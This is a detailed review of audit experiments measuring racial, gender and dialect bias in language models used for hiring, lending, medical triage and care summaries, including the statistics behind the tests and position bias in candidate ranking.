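GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, is also the only one that significantly favoured white names or men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four had no clear racial gap. Testing 14 models makes at least one false positive more likely. After a correction for this, the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant, which leaves seven models with a clear gap in favour of Black names.

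The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model. Ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women, though the small gap for Gemma-4-31B was not statistically significant after the correction. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, had no clear gender gap.

### How to calculate the gap and test it

In most pairs, the model advances both candidates or neither, and these pairs add nothing to the difference in callbacks. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only one candidate in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It chose the white-named candidate in 953 of them and the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12 percent of the total, which is the callback gap.

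McNemar's test asks whether an imbalance like this could be luck. If the model had no overall preference between the two sets of names, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 of the 1,396 should favour each side. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, the statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

The 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the statistic is 509²/1,396, or about 185.6. Fair coin tosses would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and one near 185 practically never. The test treats every pair as independent, but four pairs share each advertisement, so Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the advertisement as the unit. Their conclusions held.

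McNemar's test checks whether split pairs, in which only one of two identically qualified candidates advanced, favor one side more often than the other. It does not check whether names affect decisions at all. GPT-oss-120b split 2,803 pairs, or 11.7 percent, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its statistic is only about 0.5 because the splits went almost equally in both directions, so an employer could read the result as clean despite the number of splits.

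Some of those splits may have nothing to do with race. The model may respond to particular names, or give different answers when the same request is repeated. An auditor could separate these possibilities by submitting the same profile twice under one name, and then under two different white names. Gao and colleagues report no such comparison.

A gap is also hard to interpret without the overall rate. Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the one among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' main estimate for employers is 2.1 points, practically equal to GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. But employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent, so a two-point gap is a much smaller proportion of the model's rate. However, the model rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones,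 roughly 10 percent compared with 8 percent.

### Résumé search and teacher hiring

In an earlier and widely cited paper, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, using them to compare texts rather than write answers. They put names on more than 500 résumés, measured how close each résumé was to a job description, and kept the closest 10 percent. Résumés with white names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of tests. Résumés with men's names did better in 51.9 percent of tests, and those with women's names in 11.1 percent. Résumés with white men's names did better than those with Black men's names in every test that compared the two.

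These figures cover only the search step that comes before a chat model answers a yes-or-no question, so they are not direct evidence of how the model would answer.

The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to match the groups' shares of the US population. When they chose white names as rare as the Black ones, the preference reversed, and Black names did better in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent.

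Either choice of names is defensible. Using equally rare names separates the effect of race from that of familiarity. But real applicants' names are not equally rare, so a system that marks down unfamiliar names will disadvantage more Black applicants than white ones, whether or not it has learned anything about race.

Another early study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, used the résumés and video interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers changed names, titles and pronouns to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Eight chat models summarised each candidate and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

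The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the prompt was reworded, when the interview was left out, and when an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines was added. It also held when the job was moved to a mostly white district in West Virginia, which makes it less likely that the model was matching teachers to a diverse student body. A later summary, Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, reports similar results for 11 models and says the differences were often just a few percentage points.

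Gaebler and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the actual applicants. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white ones. If a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often, and if a 3 was enough, the pass rates were nearly equal. The sample was too small to estimate these differences precisely. Even precise estimates could have reflected real differences in qualifications, so the researchers needed the artificial versions.

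*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tested three current models and found very small effects of race and gender. A test too weak to detect bias would also find small effects, so the audit first confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidates' quality. It then tested whether weaker candidates, looser prompts or language about cultural fit would provoke bias. The effects stayed small, though the one model with downloadable weights reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

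### Mortgages and emergency patients

Experiments outside hiring do not show the same reversal. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. The prompt listed the loan's details, stated the applicant's race, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge.

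The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, about twice the effect of a 61-point drop in credit score. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The approval gap grew to 13.3 percentage points among applicants with low credit scores. Bowen and colleagues observed similar patterns in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

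Stating someone's race is a much stronger cue than giving a name. When Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) replaced the line about race with a name, the gap in approvals shrank from 8.5 points to 1.3 and the gap in interest rates to 0.10 percentage points. When the only cue was a city with many or few Black residents, approvals did not differ significantly, though the model still recommended slightly higher rates for the cities with more Black residents. An audit of this model that used only names would therefore have found much less bias than one that stated race.

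The researchers used 1,000 loans that lenders had made to check whether a real difference in risk could explain the model's recommendations. Black borrowers fell behind on payments about as often as white borrowers. But when the prompt disclosed race, the model recommended interest rates about 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with comparable credit scores, debts and down payments.

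Bowen and colleagues tried telling the model to "use no bias", which eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60 percent. Similar instructions have worked less well in hiring, where they did not remove the differences in the study of teachers. A lender or employer would therefore have to test such an instruction on its own task.

In a larger medical experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different descriptions of the patient. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the results, the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments about six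 to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

It is harder to tell which group a gap favours in medicine than in hiring. A phone screen benefits any applicant, but an invasive procedure harms a patient who does not need it. Some personal characteristics also matter clinically, so identical recommendations are not always the right standard. In this case, neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences.

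The pattern also varies by model and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on four kinds of medical work. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and estimated that women needed less pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave out minority ethnic groups when writing teaching cases.

### Why the gap in hiring may have reversed

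Gao and colleagues think post-training explains the change. They think GPT-3.5-turbo learned a preference for white names from its training text, developers overcorrected when training later models, and better methods then brought some models close to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this sequence, with racial gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 points. Wharton also raises overcorrection as a possible explanation in its account of the teacher study.

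Post-training is a plausible explanation, because developers use it to shape how a model responds to sensitive subjects. But Gao and colleagues infer its effect from release dates. A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training, as Bone and colleagues did in the work on shared models described earlier. Most of their models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training, so it can change a preference about a protected group, though not always in that group's favour.

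Some early models already favoured women, so the results don't show a simple difference between older and newer models. The 2023 result in the comparison comes from only one model, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities when it rated teachers. OpenAI released several versions under that name, and the two studies used different prompts, rating scales and jobs, so any of these could explain the disagreement. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, and found that across all of them, women were about 14 percent more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

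Release date doesn't explain the differences among later models either. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B four months apart. Of the 14 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while Llama-3.3-70B had no clear gap.

Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, which would suggest a common cause. That correlation depends on including GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the 12 later models with results for both race and gender, the correlation calculated from the published gaps is about −0.07, which is effectively zero. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had by far the largest preference for women and no clear racial gap.

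The direction of a gap can also depend on what the model is asked. Five of the seven models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested recommended lower pay for women on average, even though the models were more likely to hire them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was between 1 and 3 percent higher for men. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women by 1.85 points in the yes-or-no test.

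The résumés in that salary experiment differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When Keita and colleagues kept the wording the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter still gave the male version a higher estimate. Only one of the four did so when acting as a senior expert. Part of the pay gap therefore comes from the gender signals themselves, and that part can shrink or disappear when the model plays a different role.

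The evidence for a reversal is strong for one task, making quick yes-or-no decisions about entry-level candidates in the United States. Post-training probably contributed, but no experiment has isolated it as the cause. The mortgage results make it unsafe to assume that models released since 2024 generally favour Black applicants.

### Class, artificial prompts and hidden averages

A name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this using birth records and found little relationship between the education of mothers who chose a name and the callbacks it received. Kline and colleagues could not detect differences between individual names within the same race and sex, which suggests that employers were mainly responding to race and gender. Both checks concern human employers, and a model may respond to other properties of a name, such as how often it appeared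 in the training text.

Distinctive names also represent only some applicants. Many Black Americans have names that an employer would not recognise as Black, and an audit based on distinctive names provides little evidence of how a system treats them. Auditors can at least check that a model recognises the identity a name is meant to convey. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to identify each invented applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time.

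The prompts in these experiments are simpler than those in commercial products. Gao and colleagues gave the model no list of required skills and no company policy, and asked for a one-word answer. *Minimal But Conditional* found a modest preference for candidates who seemed more experienced, but only when the prompt was casual. Realistic details can have a larger effect. Keita and colleagues cite hiring tests in which adding such details produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions to avoid bias.

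An average can also hide large gaps in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data. If a model treated names equally in 90 percent of jobs and favoured white names by 20 points in the rest, the overall gap would be only 2 points. If it favoured white names by 5 points in half of all jobs and Black names by 5 points in the other half, the overall gap would be zero. Gao and colleagues report no breakdown by occupation, and four pairs are too few to judge a single advertisement. Results did vary by occupation in the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested, which favoured Black names only for secondary school teachers and one group of managers.

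A system can pass a name test because it never receives the name. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teachers' files and had the model rate them again. The differences between groups of real applicants barely changed, and models could still accurately infer race and gender from the remaining text.

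## Experiments that vary dialect, wording and written summaries

If a model can infer race and gender after an auditor has removed the names, the remaining text must contain a proxy for them, which could be dialect, a club membership or the adjectives applicants use about themselves. Post-training can teach a model to treat two names alike without changing how it responds to these proxies, since the training examples may not cover them. A model can also give two people the same yes-or-no answer but describe them differently, and the description may influence a later decision.

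### Matched texts in two dialects

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In "they be feelin too real", for example, "be" marks something that happens habitually. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, introduced the standard test of how language models respond to the dialect. They adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. They replaced the recordings with tweets, and their prompts never mentioned race. In one comparison, they paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since real speakers differ in what they talk about, and got similar results.

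Hofmann and colleagues put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model considered various next words. For an adjective *x*, the comparison of matched texts is

association(*x*) = average over all pairs of log [*P*(*x* | African American English) / *P*(*x* | standard English)].

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the original tweet and 1 percent after the translation. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. If the average of these logarithms is positive, the model associates the word more with African American English, and if it is negative, more with standard English. An average of zero means that the dialect makes no difference.

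The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys since 1933. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. Occupations that the models linked more strongly to African American English tended to have lower prestige.

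In two further experiments, the models judged imaginary defendants based only on a tweet by each defendant. For an unspecified crime, the models preferred conviction 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. These figures don't predict real verdicts, because courts don't decide cases this way and the tweets had no bearing on guilt. But they show that dialect alone can change a model's answer when it should be irrelevant.

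Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a general bias against errors could adequately explain the models' associations with African American English. They tested these explanations with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with noisy text. The associations also grew stronger when a text contained more features of African American English.

When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but the strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had not been trained on human feedback, a common form of post-training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the direct answers rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while the favourability of the dialect associations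 barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may differ in other ways too, so this comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Whether newer models still do it

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study gave each model a name test and a dialect test. In the name test, all 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average, though no single model's gap was statistically significant. In the dialect test, all 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable, by 30.5 points on average, and the gap was significant for 14 models.

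An auditor who used only names could therefore conclude that these models slightly favour Black applicants. But 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, and the average difference across all 19 was 6 points.

The 30-point gap comes from just 15 pairs of short self-introductions, which Törnberg wrote by applying a list of dialect features to standard English. Real writers may use fewer of these features at once. Each prompt contained ten texts, usually a mix of the two dialects, which may have made the contrast more noticeable.

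In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a contrast. They asked DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B to rate the tweets from the original study from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first separately and then in pairs. They measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, here the average difference between the two ratings in a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

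When the models rated the tweets separately, they scored the standard versions higher on "articulation", with a *d* of about 0.6 to 0.7. Showing the two versions together widened most of the gaps. For DeepSeek-V3, *d* rose by an average of 52 percent across the traits. A tool that scores applicants one at a time may therefore show less dialect bias than the same model would when comparing them.

Labelling the tweets by dialect widened the side-by-side gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that models are more positive when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, whereas the newer prompts named the dialect of a particular text the model had to rate.

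According to Keita and colleagues, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that pass explicit tests of bias still show stereotypes when they compare two candidates. One possible reason is that, unlike a choice between two people, a direct question about a group resembles the questions that developers train models to answer carefully.

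In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the original study on Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini. They gave the models 15 pairs of sentences and asked them to pick three adjectives for each writer from a fixed list. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 10 of the 15 writers of African American English and 3 of the 15 writers of standard English, and "intelligent" for 7 and 14, respectively. Phi-4 Mini showed the smallest gap.

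Some of these pairs were poorly matched. In one, "exhausted" became "tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word as well as changing the dialect. The study is too small to estimate the size of the effect, but it found an effect in the same direction as the other studies. So dialect bias persists in models released as late as 2025, and these experiments do not cover later ones.

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of the original researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that companies were "playing whack-a-mole" and had improved only on the things critics had pointed out. Törnberg similarly argues that, in hiring, developers correct for names and leave dialect alone because an auditor can easily spot a lower score for a Black-sounding name. Both explanations fit the results, but neither researcher observed how the companies trained their models.

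Attempts to correct dialect bias directly have had mixed success. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard one. This narrowed the gap between the two versions' ratings on about half of the traits and widened it on others. Results were no more consistent when the model compared tweets side by side. Telling a model to be fair often reduced the gap, but the effect depended on the wording of the instruction and varied from run to run.

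### Separating a name from the words around it

Most résumés are in standard English, but applicants still describe themselves differently. The salary experiment by Keita and colleagues also examined how much of a gender gap comes from these differences. Each résumé had twelve versions, one male and one female for each of six racial or ethnic groups. Salaries were 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of the five models and two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training.

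This gap could be explained by the identity header (name, title and pronouns) or by the gender-coded descriptors (an opening adjective, a phrase about leadership and a sentence about the applicant as a colleague). To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and added crossed versions, which paired a man's header with the female-coded descriptors and a woman's header with the male-coded ones.

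Let *S*(*h*, *d*) be the average salary estimate for header *h* and descriptors *d*, each of which can be female (*f*) or male (*m*). Then

header effect = ½[*S*(*m*, *f*) − *S*(*f*, *f*)] + ½[*S*(*m*, *m*) − *S*(*f*, *m*)],

descriptor effect = ½[*S*(*f*, *m*) − *S*(*f*, *f*)] + ½[*S*(*m*, *m*) − *S*(*m*, *f*)].

Adding the two lines cancels the crossed terms and leaves *S*(*m*, *m*) − *S*(*f*, *f*), the gap between the original male and female versions. The two effects therefore account for the whole gap. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions. A dagger marks a result that is not statistically significant.

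| Model | Header effect, recruiter | Descriptor effect, recruiter | Header effect, senior expert | Descriptor effect, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41† | +1.03 | −0.19† | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45† | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47† | +2.85 |

The male-coded descriptors raised the estimate in all eight cases, even where the header had no clear effect. For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptors account for the whole gap, so hiding names and pronouns from this model would probably not reduce it. For DeepSeek in the role of recruiter, the header accounts for 59 percent of the gap.

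Telling a model what to pay attention to did not eliminate the gap. In eight of the ten combinations, the gap was larger when Keita and colleagues told the model to base its estimate on the name only, even though it still received the whole résumé. They treat this as a stress test because the instruction encourages the model to rely on the name.

The study appeared in late 2026, but several of its models are old. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, so the crossed experiment could not include it, and GPT-4o-mini and the version of Mistral tested date from 2024 or earlier. The results are better evidence of how wording can produce a gap than of how large the gap is in current products.

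### When the wording is relevant to the job

An employer could object that these experiments change more than identity. A "business leader" may have managed people, and a "board committee chair" has held a particular position. A model that estimates a higher salary for an applicant with such experience is working as intended. Keita and colleagues accept that some of their descriptors could be professionally relevant.

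Pairs in which both versions contained the phrase "business leader" partly address the objection. The average estimate was still higher for men in all ten combinations, and clearly higher in six. But the opening adjective and the sentence about colleagues still differed, so this check rules out only the leadership phrase as the full explanation.

The objection is stronger for the study's comparisons between racial groups. The Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions mentioned a language, which is a useful skill in many jobs, and every group had its own list of affiliations. In a check on 504 versions, four models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants almost every time, but identified white applicants only 8 percent of the time and mostly answered that they could not tell. A salary difference between two groups could therefore reflect a language, an affiliation or how obvious the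 applicant's background was.

Törnberg's largest dialect gap was for professional tone, where African American English scored 77 points lower than standard English. Törnberg argues that this has no linguistic basis, because the dialect follows rules as fully as standard English does. But professional tone is a social convention, and an employer hiring someone to write press releases may have a good reason to care about it. The same penalty would be much harder to justify for a warehouse job.

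Relevance cannot explain the models' judgments about character. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick associated 22 percent of the introductions in African American English with prison, but none of the introductions with identical content in standard English.

In legal terms, a lower salary estimate because of a woman's name would be disparate treatment. A lower estimate for anyone who writes "empathetic" could be disparate impact if women use the word more often than equally qualified men and the word doesn't predict job performance. None of these experiments measured performance, so they can show that a model responds to a word but not whether the word predicts performance.

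How much dialect matters also depends on what text a system receives. Applicants can edit a résumé into standard English, but they have less control over an interview transcript or old social media posts, which Hofmann and colleagues note some screening systems may use.

### Descriptions that feed into later decisions

A small shift in a model's assessment of an applicant can change its written description of them even when its yes-or-no answer stays the same. The answer changes only if the assessment crosses a cut-off, whereas the description involves many choices of wording. For instance, the models in the salary study also wrote a short recommendation for each applicant. They used a larger share of warm adjectives for the female versions and a larger share of assertive ones for the male versions.

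Much of this difference came from the models repeating words already in the résumé. When Keita and colleagues kept the descriptors the same, changing the header had a statistically significant effect in only one of 16 comparisons, where it made the male version's recommendation less assertive. A recruiter reading such a recommendation could mistake the applicant's own choice of words for the model's independent assessment.

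Free-text answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. Keita and colleagues asked for lists of suitable jobs and found that the lists for male and female versions of a résumé had few titles in common. They then ran a small check with GPT-4o-mini on eight résumés, measuring the overlap between the top five titles in two answers on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.52 when the prompts were exactly the same and 0.53 when one was for a man and the other for a woman, so without the repeated prompts, random variation would have looked like gender bias.

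In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied almost a million résumé summaries. They put names representing eight combinations of race and gender on 1,073 invented résumés, and had four models summarise each one for a real job advertisement. The first three sentences of every summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job. They ran every prompt twice to see how much the text changed when the name stayed the same.

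The factual sentences and the average tone of the fourth sentence stayed largely stable when the name changed. However, large changes in how the fourth sentence presented an applicant were more common between names than between repeated runs with the same name, especially for the three models with downloadable weights. In one example, Llama's sentence about an applicant for chief executive mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The second phrase makes the applicant sound more like someone who has already managed staff. A separate program that measures how much agency a sentence conveys scored the two versions 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1.

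Nghiem and colleagues then asked two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, to rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. Some groups consistently scored higher than others when the models read the original résumés. These differences nearly disappeared when the models read only the fourth sentence, but the scores for an individual résumé varied more. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same résumé under eight names differed by at least two points in 14.0 percent of cases, up from 5.4 percent when it read the original résumé.

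To see how this could affect decisions, the researchers calculated how often two names would fall on opposite sides of a pass mark. If *k* of the eight versions pass, the share of pairs that disagree is

*k*(8 − *k*)/28,

because eight names form 28 pairs. If one version fails and seven pass, the share is 7/28, or 25 percent. With a pass mark of 6, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 5.6 percent for the résumé to 8.8 percent for the fourth sentence. Gemma's rose from 2.9 to 10.2 percent. When the two models read the whole summary, both averages were 4.4 percent, so the facts offset much of the instability.

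It is debatable whether this instability amounts to bias. Nghiem and colleagues argue that it does, because an applicant's score should not depend on the name, even if no group loses on average. But in 72 to 88 percent of the cases where the fourth sentence shifted unusually far after a name change, it also did so when the prompt was rerun with the same name. Most of the affected summaries were therefore unstable anyway, and the name was often not the main cause. Instability is still a problem for an applicant who narrowly fails, and a vendor can easily check for it by running the same prompt twice and sending unstable cases to a person.

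The clearest evidence of a consistent difference between groups comes from care records. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used a London local authority's notes on the needs of 617 older people. He made a male and a female version of each note, checked that they matched sentence by sentence, and had four models summarise both. Two of the models were from 2019, and the others were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024.

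Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. For men, Gemma used about 5 percent more words related to physical health and 8 percent more related to mental health than it did for women. It used "complex", often in the phrase "complex medical history", 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's said that a hospital had treated him for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

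Gemma was mainly leaving out details about women, not inventing illnesses for the men. Rickman checked for invented illnesses by searching all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original notes, and found only 18 such errors across the four models.

An auditor who measured only tone could have drawn the wrong conclusion from these summaries. Gemma's language was more positive about women, which would help in a job reference but can be a disadvantage in a care assessment. Councils allocate services by need, and a cheerful summary may make a person seem to need less help. Rickman did not test whether care workers would offer women less help.

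The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 suggests that the problem is avoidable. A later commentary, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. It also says that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional ones, but Rickman reported that Gemma used more mental-health terms for men. The model that used "emotional" more often for women was BART, one of the two from 2019. Rickman also cites other researchers who found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia, so a council would need to test a model on records like its own.

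## Experiments in which models compare and rank candidates

Most of the experiments so far asked a model about one person at a time. An employer with four interview slots has to choose between applicants, and some screening systems use the model to do this. A score depends on the prompt and one applicant's file, while a comparison also depends on who else is in the prompt, their order, and whether the model may declare a tie.

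Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's preferences change when it compares two cover letters directly instead of scoring each separately. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked five models to assess both versions. Direct comparison tended to produce more extreme ratings. For three of the six contrasts, the average preference differed significantly between the two methods.

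### How comparisons become a ranking

The quickest way to rank candidates is to put them all in one prompt and ask the model to rank them. Four candidates can be listed in 24 different orders and ten in more than 3.6 million, so an auditor can test every order only when the list is short.

The alternative is to compare candidates two at a time. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, or 90 requests if the model sees each pair in both orders. A program then converts the wins and losses into a ranking, often with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate *i* a strength *s*ᵢ such that

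P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ)].

Two candidates of equal strength each win half the time, and a candidate whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins about 73 percent of the time. The program finds the strengths that best fit the results and sorts the candidates by them. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, cites research in which this method produced more reliable rankings than asking models for grades. But if a model favours whichever candidate comes first, the estimated strength of a candidate that came first in most of its pairs will be too high.

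### Position bias

Suppose that Ana and Ben are equally qualified, and a model always picks the person listed first. Swapping their order changes the winner, but an employer who asks the model only once sees a clear decision and has no reason to suspect that the order produced it.

Asking in both orders separates the two effects. If *p*₁ is the probability that the model picks Ana when she comes first, and *p*₂ the probability when she comes second, then

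preference for Ana = (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2,

pull of the first position = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2.

In the example, *p*₁ is 1 and *p*₂ is 0, so the preference is 0.5, which means the model favors neither candidate, and the pull is 0.5, the largest possible. If *p*₁ were 0.9 and *p*₂ were 0.3, the model would slightly prefer Ana (0.6), but she would still usually lose when listed second.

Averaging results over both orders keeps position bias from distorting an audit, but it does not protect applicants if the employer's own system uses only one order. If that system lists people alphabetically, position bias could favor applicants with certain surnames.

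Studies differ on which position benefits. In the pairwise test by Roy and colleagues, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, by 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When it came first, those two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, although the format also allowed ties. With four résumés, the strongest did best when listed last and worse the closer it was to the top. A larger audit, described below, found a small advantage for the candidate listed first.

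*Fragile Preferences* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In its résumé comparisons, models favoured the first option when all the options were strong and later options when quality was lower. In groups of three, models also favoured the middle option. Roy and colleagues often paired a complete résumé with one that lacked required skills, so their result may fit this pattern. However, they used different models, and nobody has tested the explanation on their data.

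A model's choice may depend on an option's label as well as its position. A model that tends to choose the letter A will appear to favour the first option if that option is always labelled A. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews this dispute and concludes that researchers have established the size of the bias but not its direction. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) suggests that asking which item a model would "select first", instead of which it prefers, may strengthen a preference for items that come earlier in the alphabet.

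*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that an option's position affected choices mostly when the options were nearly equal in value. In hiring, these are choices between candidates near the cut-off, where an arbitrary preference is most likely to decide who gets an interview.

### Six formats for the same résumés

Scoring people separately avoids position bias, but with some scoring formats, differences in qualifications barely affect the results. Roy and colleagues measured this with 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé with all the required qualifications. The researchers made seven weaker versions, each missing one to three required qualifications, and seven stronger versions that added up to three preferred qualifications. Fifteen people with experience in the fields compared edited résumés with the baselines, and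 about 80 percent of their judgments agreed with the intended order.

Four models assessed every résumé 20 times. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the average answer moved in the right direction after three qualifications were removed or added.

| Model | Three required removed: yes/no | 1–5 grade | 0–100 score | Three preferred added: yes/no | 1–5 grade | 0–100 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
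| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

The 0–100 score did best partly because the test counted any drop in the average, however small, and a fine scale can register small drops. A yes-or-no answer also can't improve if the model already shortlists the baseline every time. Still, removing three required qualifications from the résumé made Nemotron-3-Ultra less likely to shortlist it for only two of 14 jobs, which is a serious failure for a screening tool.

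Breaking the judgment into parts did not reliably solve the problem. In the rubric format, where models check whether each qualification is present, all four reliably detected added qualifications. Their detection rates for missing ones ranged from 26 percent (MiniMax-M3) to 87 percent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so an employer using a rubric would still have to check the models' answers.

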